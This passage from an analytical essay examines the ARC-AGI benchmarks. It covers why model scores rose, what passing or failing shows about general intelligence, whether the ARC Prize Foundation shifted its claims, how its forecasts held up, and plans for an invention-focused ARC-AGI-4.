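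The case for practice is strongest for ARC-AGI-2. It came out in a format that models already knew, with a large public training set and answers that a computer can check. GPT-5.2 lost a larger share of its score there when the digits changed, although that result rests on two runs. The winners of the 2025 offline competition openly relied on synthetic puzzles. But practice has limits. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC's heavy use of synthetic data got it to 24%, and Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's model on 96,000 more puzzles without improving the score. Most of the leading models' gains probably also needed better reasoning, and outsiders can't work out how much each contributed.

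Fixable faults explain an unusually large part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, mainly because the original setup discarded so much of what the models had worked out. But they don't explain most of it, because scores rose from under 1% to 81.2% in under eight months with the Standard harness, which still discards private reasoning. Practice on similar games may explain some of that rise, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

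The common claim that scaling solved ARC is true if "scaling" covers everything that has grown. But the most familiar kind, larger models trained on more text, did little for ARC-AGI-1 between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and some improvements needed no extra computation when solving a problem. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, equals o3-preview's best score on ARC-AGI-1 without making a thousand attempts at each puzzle. The offline competition's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 nearly quadrupled in a year on hardware that was no more powerful. When the Foundation let Astra keep its reasoning between moves, its score rose and the run cost less.

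## What solving a version does and does not show about general intelligence

By late 2026, models had scored above 95% on all three versions, if their best ARC-AGI-3 scores count. The Foundation still says that none of these models is an AGI. It argues that a system that fails an easy test lacks general intelligence, but one that passes may lack it too. That reasoning is sound in principle, though it depends on some assumptions, and the Foundation hasn't always followed it.

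### The residual gap

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that could "acquire any skill a human can" using no more resources than a person would. The "residual gap" is whatever people can learn efficiently but AI still cannot. Each version of the benchmark measures part of that gap, and by this definition AGI will have arrived when no gap is left.

In ARC Prize's December 2024 post on o3, Chollet offered a more practical sign of AGI. He wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for "regular humans" but hard for AI.

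These two standards don't quite match. "Any skill a human can" acquire presumably includes founding a new branch of mathematics, which a few people have done but regular humans don't find easy. A system could therefore match regular humans at everything they find easy and still not meet the definition.

What counts as "efficiently" also depends on the unit of measurement. GPT-6 Astra already uses fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels of the games, but people probably use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, or less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's run at max effort cost about $315 per game. That is a ratio of nearly half a million, but Astra's figure is a retail price that also covers chips and staff, so the difference in energy must be much smaller.

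### What a fail and a pass can show

The Foundation treats solving a version of ARC-AGI as necessary for general intelligence, but not as proof of it. Similarly, a mathematician must be able to add 7 and 5, but so can many people who aren't mathematicians.

A pass is still evidence, and probability theory gives a way to say how much. Write $G$ for "the system is generally intelligent". Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

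Suppose you give a new model a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and you are sure that any generally intelligent model would pass. If half of the models that aren't generally intelligent would pass too, a pass should raise your estimate to about 18%. If only one in 100 of them would, a pass should raise it to about 92%. So a pass is weaker evidence of general intelligence the more easily a system can get one by other means, such as practice on millions of similar puzzles.

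Chollet denied that o3 was an AGI mainly because it still failed some very easy tasks. If he is right, a system without general intelligence can score 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so passing that version is fairly weak evidence of general intelligence.

Inferring from a failure that a system lacks general intelligence is also questionable, because it assumes that anything with general intelligence would pass. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the games, yet nobody concludes that the testers who did poorly lack general intelligence. A low score should therefore count as a failure only if it is far below what ordinary people score, as the models' scores of under 1% were in March 2026.

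It also assumes that the test lets a system show what it can do. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing only two memory settings. Much of Sol's failure came from forgetting, and no one could tell that from the score alone. This is true even if a general intelligence should cope with having only its own notes, as the Foundation believes.

### What the Foundation said as scores rose

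The Foundation maintained its view after the o3 result. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough, "arguably approaching human-level performance in the ARC-AGI domain", but wrote in the same post that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI". A few weeks later, he wrote on social media that solving the first version shows some fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, but reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence.

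When the Foundation previewed the games in 2025, it made the other half of the argument, about what failing them shows. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," it wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. This is consistent with what Chollet had said about o3.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper for the full release, is less consistent. It calls the gap "definitionally a moving target", which implies that a perfect score wouldn't close it, but it also says the official leaderboard should help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". A reader who took that literally would have thought in March that AI had made almost no progress toward general intelligence, and in September that it had nearly reached it. The Foundation didn't believe that in September, so it shouldn't have encouraged people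 to read the scores as a measure of how close AI was.

After Astra, ARC Prize returned to the cautious interpretation. It said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and repeated its statement from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

The post could have made a simpler argument. The Foundation expects a future AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness, and by December no model had scored above 81.2% that way, so by its own account no model had yet met one of the conditions for AGI. Instead the post says that Astra "clears this bar", apparently on the strength of the other harness. (A score of 81.2% is well above the average tester's, so this argument would also have made AGI a higher standard than ordinary human performance.)

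### Whether the goalposts moved

Releasing a harder test after an easier one, as schools do every year, is not in itself moving the goalposts. Critics can make a stronger case by comparing how the Foundation describes its tests before and after models solve them.

In 2019, Chollet argued that ARC could measure a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons of general intelligence between machines and people. In January 2025, a month after o3's result, he described the same puzzles as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence. The description of the games changed in a similar way. In spring 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* presented them as the only unsaturated benchmark of "general agentic intelligence". In September, ARC Prize pointed out that they have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real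 world, all of which was also true in the spring.

People tend to make claims about AGI when scores are low, but to stress that the test is narrow when scores are high. If this continues for every version, results from the series can only count against AI.

The Foundation replies that it always planned to keep revising the benchmark, and there is good evidence for this. Chollet's sign of AGI, that nobody can make new tasks of the right kind, only makes sense if people keep trying to make them. When o3's result came out, ARC-AGI-2 had been in development for years and work on a third version had begun, so neither was started in response to that result. A year later, ARC Prize said it would keep revising the benchmarks until no gap was left.

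Case and Danger, who built the symbolic solver AlexNot and don't work for the Foundation, also say it is a popular misconception that ARC-AGI was meant to detect AGI. They think it detects the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. They compare the first version to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became a standard beginner's test for machine vision. Reading digits was a real achievement for a computer, but it didn't mean that computers could see as well as people.

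The reply answers the charge that a pass once meant AGI and later did not. In the post announcing o3's score, Chollet denied that a pass meant AGI and said the Foundation had repeated the point dozens of times that year. The reply is weaker against the complaint about emphasis, because the 2019 paper was more ambitious than "bare minimum" suggests, and a warning about a test's limits is more useful before anyone has passed it.

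### What would count against the Foundation's view

Solving one version of ARC-AGI is never enough to show general intelligence, so no single score can refute the claim that AI lacks it. By Chollet's criterion, the Foundation would have to accept that AGI had arrived if designers kept looking for tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI but stopped finding any.

It might be hard to tell when that had happened. Chollet said "impossible", and a year of failed attempts could just mean that the designers had run out of ideas. It is also unclear which tasks count. If a robot couldn't learn to fold shirts, a skill most people pick up quickly, the gap would seem to remain open because the definition covers "any skill", although the ARC tests involve no physical skills.

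The standard could also be too strict. A system that could do every paid job better than people would still fail to meet it if the system had one odd blind spot, say for a certain kind of spiral. Some tasks are surely easy for AI and hard for people, and nobody thinks these show that people lack general intelligence.

The Foundation tried 414 candidate games on people. For the next version, it could make the idea easier to test by also reporting what share of the human-solvable candidates defeated the best models on a first attempt. If half did, the gap between people and AI would be obvious, but if only one in 1,000 did, AI would be close to the point Chollet described, whatever it scored on the games that were kept.

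### The Foundation's forecasts

The Foundation has also made predictions that events can test more directly. These come from ARC Prize's o3 post of December 2024 and ARC Prize's review of December 2025:

| Date | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation | The o3 that OpenAI released, a different model, scored 3% |
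| December 2024 | A smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training | No published result shows this, and the average tester got between 50% and 60% |
| December 2024 | AI would soon compete with people on cost per puzzle | By June 2025, o3 cost a tenth of the roughly $5 paid to people, but solved only 60.8% |
| December 2025 | Solving ARC-AGI-2 efficiently would take new scientific ideas | A year later an offline entry scored 91.25% on a budget of about 42 cents a puzzle |
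| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas | Astra scored 99.9% five months after the release |

The first forecast was right, and if anything it overestimated o3. The last two are hard to grade, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what went into Astra, and it isn't clear whether the winning offline entry contained a new scientific idea or just very good engineering. The Foundation was plainly wrong about how long people would keep needing fewer moves than AI systems.

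In December 2025, ARC Prize made its boldest statement, writing that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well within the realm of science fiction". The paper on the games repeated the sentence a few months later but changed the ending to "well outside our reach".

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, the Foundation discussed both proofs in its December results and took them to show that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalized them, using the same goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration that ARC-AGI-3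 tests.

The phrase "exhaustively work through" seems too dismissive. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so nobody proves the Riemann hypothesis just by checking them one by one, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years. If a person had proved it alone, most people would readily call that person inventive.

The Foundation can still partly defend its statement. People posed both problems, and a computer can check the answers, so mathematics is the kind of field where the Foundation already expected AI to do well. People also supplied some of the ideas. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The statement was also about *efficient* adaptation,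 but OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, also provides some outside support. It concludes, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

The statement may therefore still be true if it is read narrowly, so that only opening up a new field counts and solving a famous old problem doesn't. But the Foundation never said which it meant, and a reader in spring 2026 would hardly have taken "well outside our reach" to allow for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the year.

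### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The next version is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the Foundation calls the invention gap, with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize had said after Astra that it was looking into how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses those improvements to improve itself further. Little else is public, and Case and Danger, who sketch how AlexNot might be extended to the new test, note that no official release material existed when they wrote.

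The choice of subject fits the Foundation's view of the gap between humans and AI. ARC Prize writes on its page defining AGI that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". But most humans rarely invent anything important, and the series began with puzzles that are relatively easy for people. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize contrasted its puzzles with the "PhD++" problems in other benchmarks, which demand expert knowledge or superhuman skill.

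A test that requires new ideas could stay easy for people if the ideas only had to be new to the player. For example, a game could provide a few blocks, some sticky and some springy, and the player would have to use them to get a ball across a gap. Many contraptions would work, and an untrained person could probably build one in a few minutes. The software could check whether the ball arrived. Building such a contraption would be a small invention, and a model that couldn't do it would lack an ability that ordinary people have.

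If a test required an idea that was new to the world, nearly everyone would fail, so failing would no longer show a lack of general intelligence. Passing would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than it is now, because few systems could pass without being able to invent. But a machine might still be brilliant at inventing in one field and poor at learning in others. Scoring would also be harder, because someone would have to judge whether an idea was both new and good.

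A test of that second kind would suit the Foundation's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire, but it would drop the requirement that regular people find the tasks easy. If the Foundation chose it because it could no longer find enough easy tasks that defeat AI, Chollet's sign of AGI would be close to appearing. But the Foundation may still have plenty of those tasks and consider invention more important. It could settle the question by saying how many such tasks it has.
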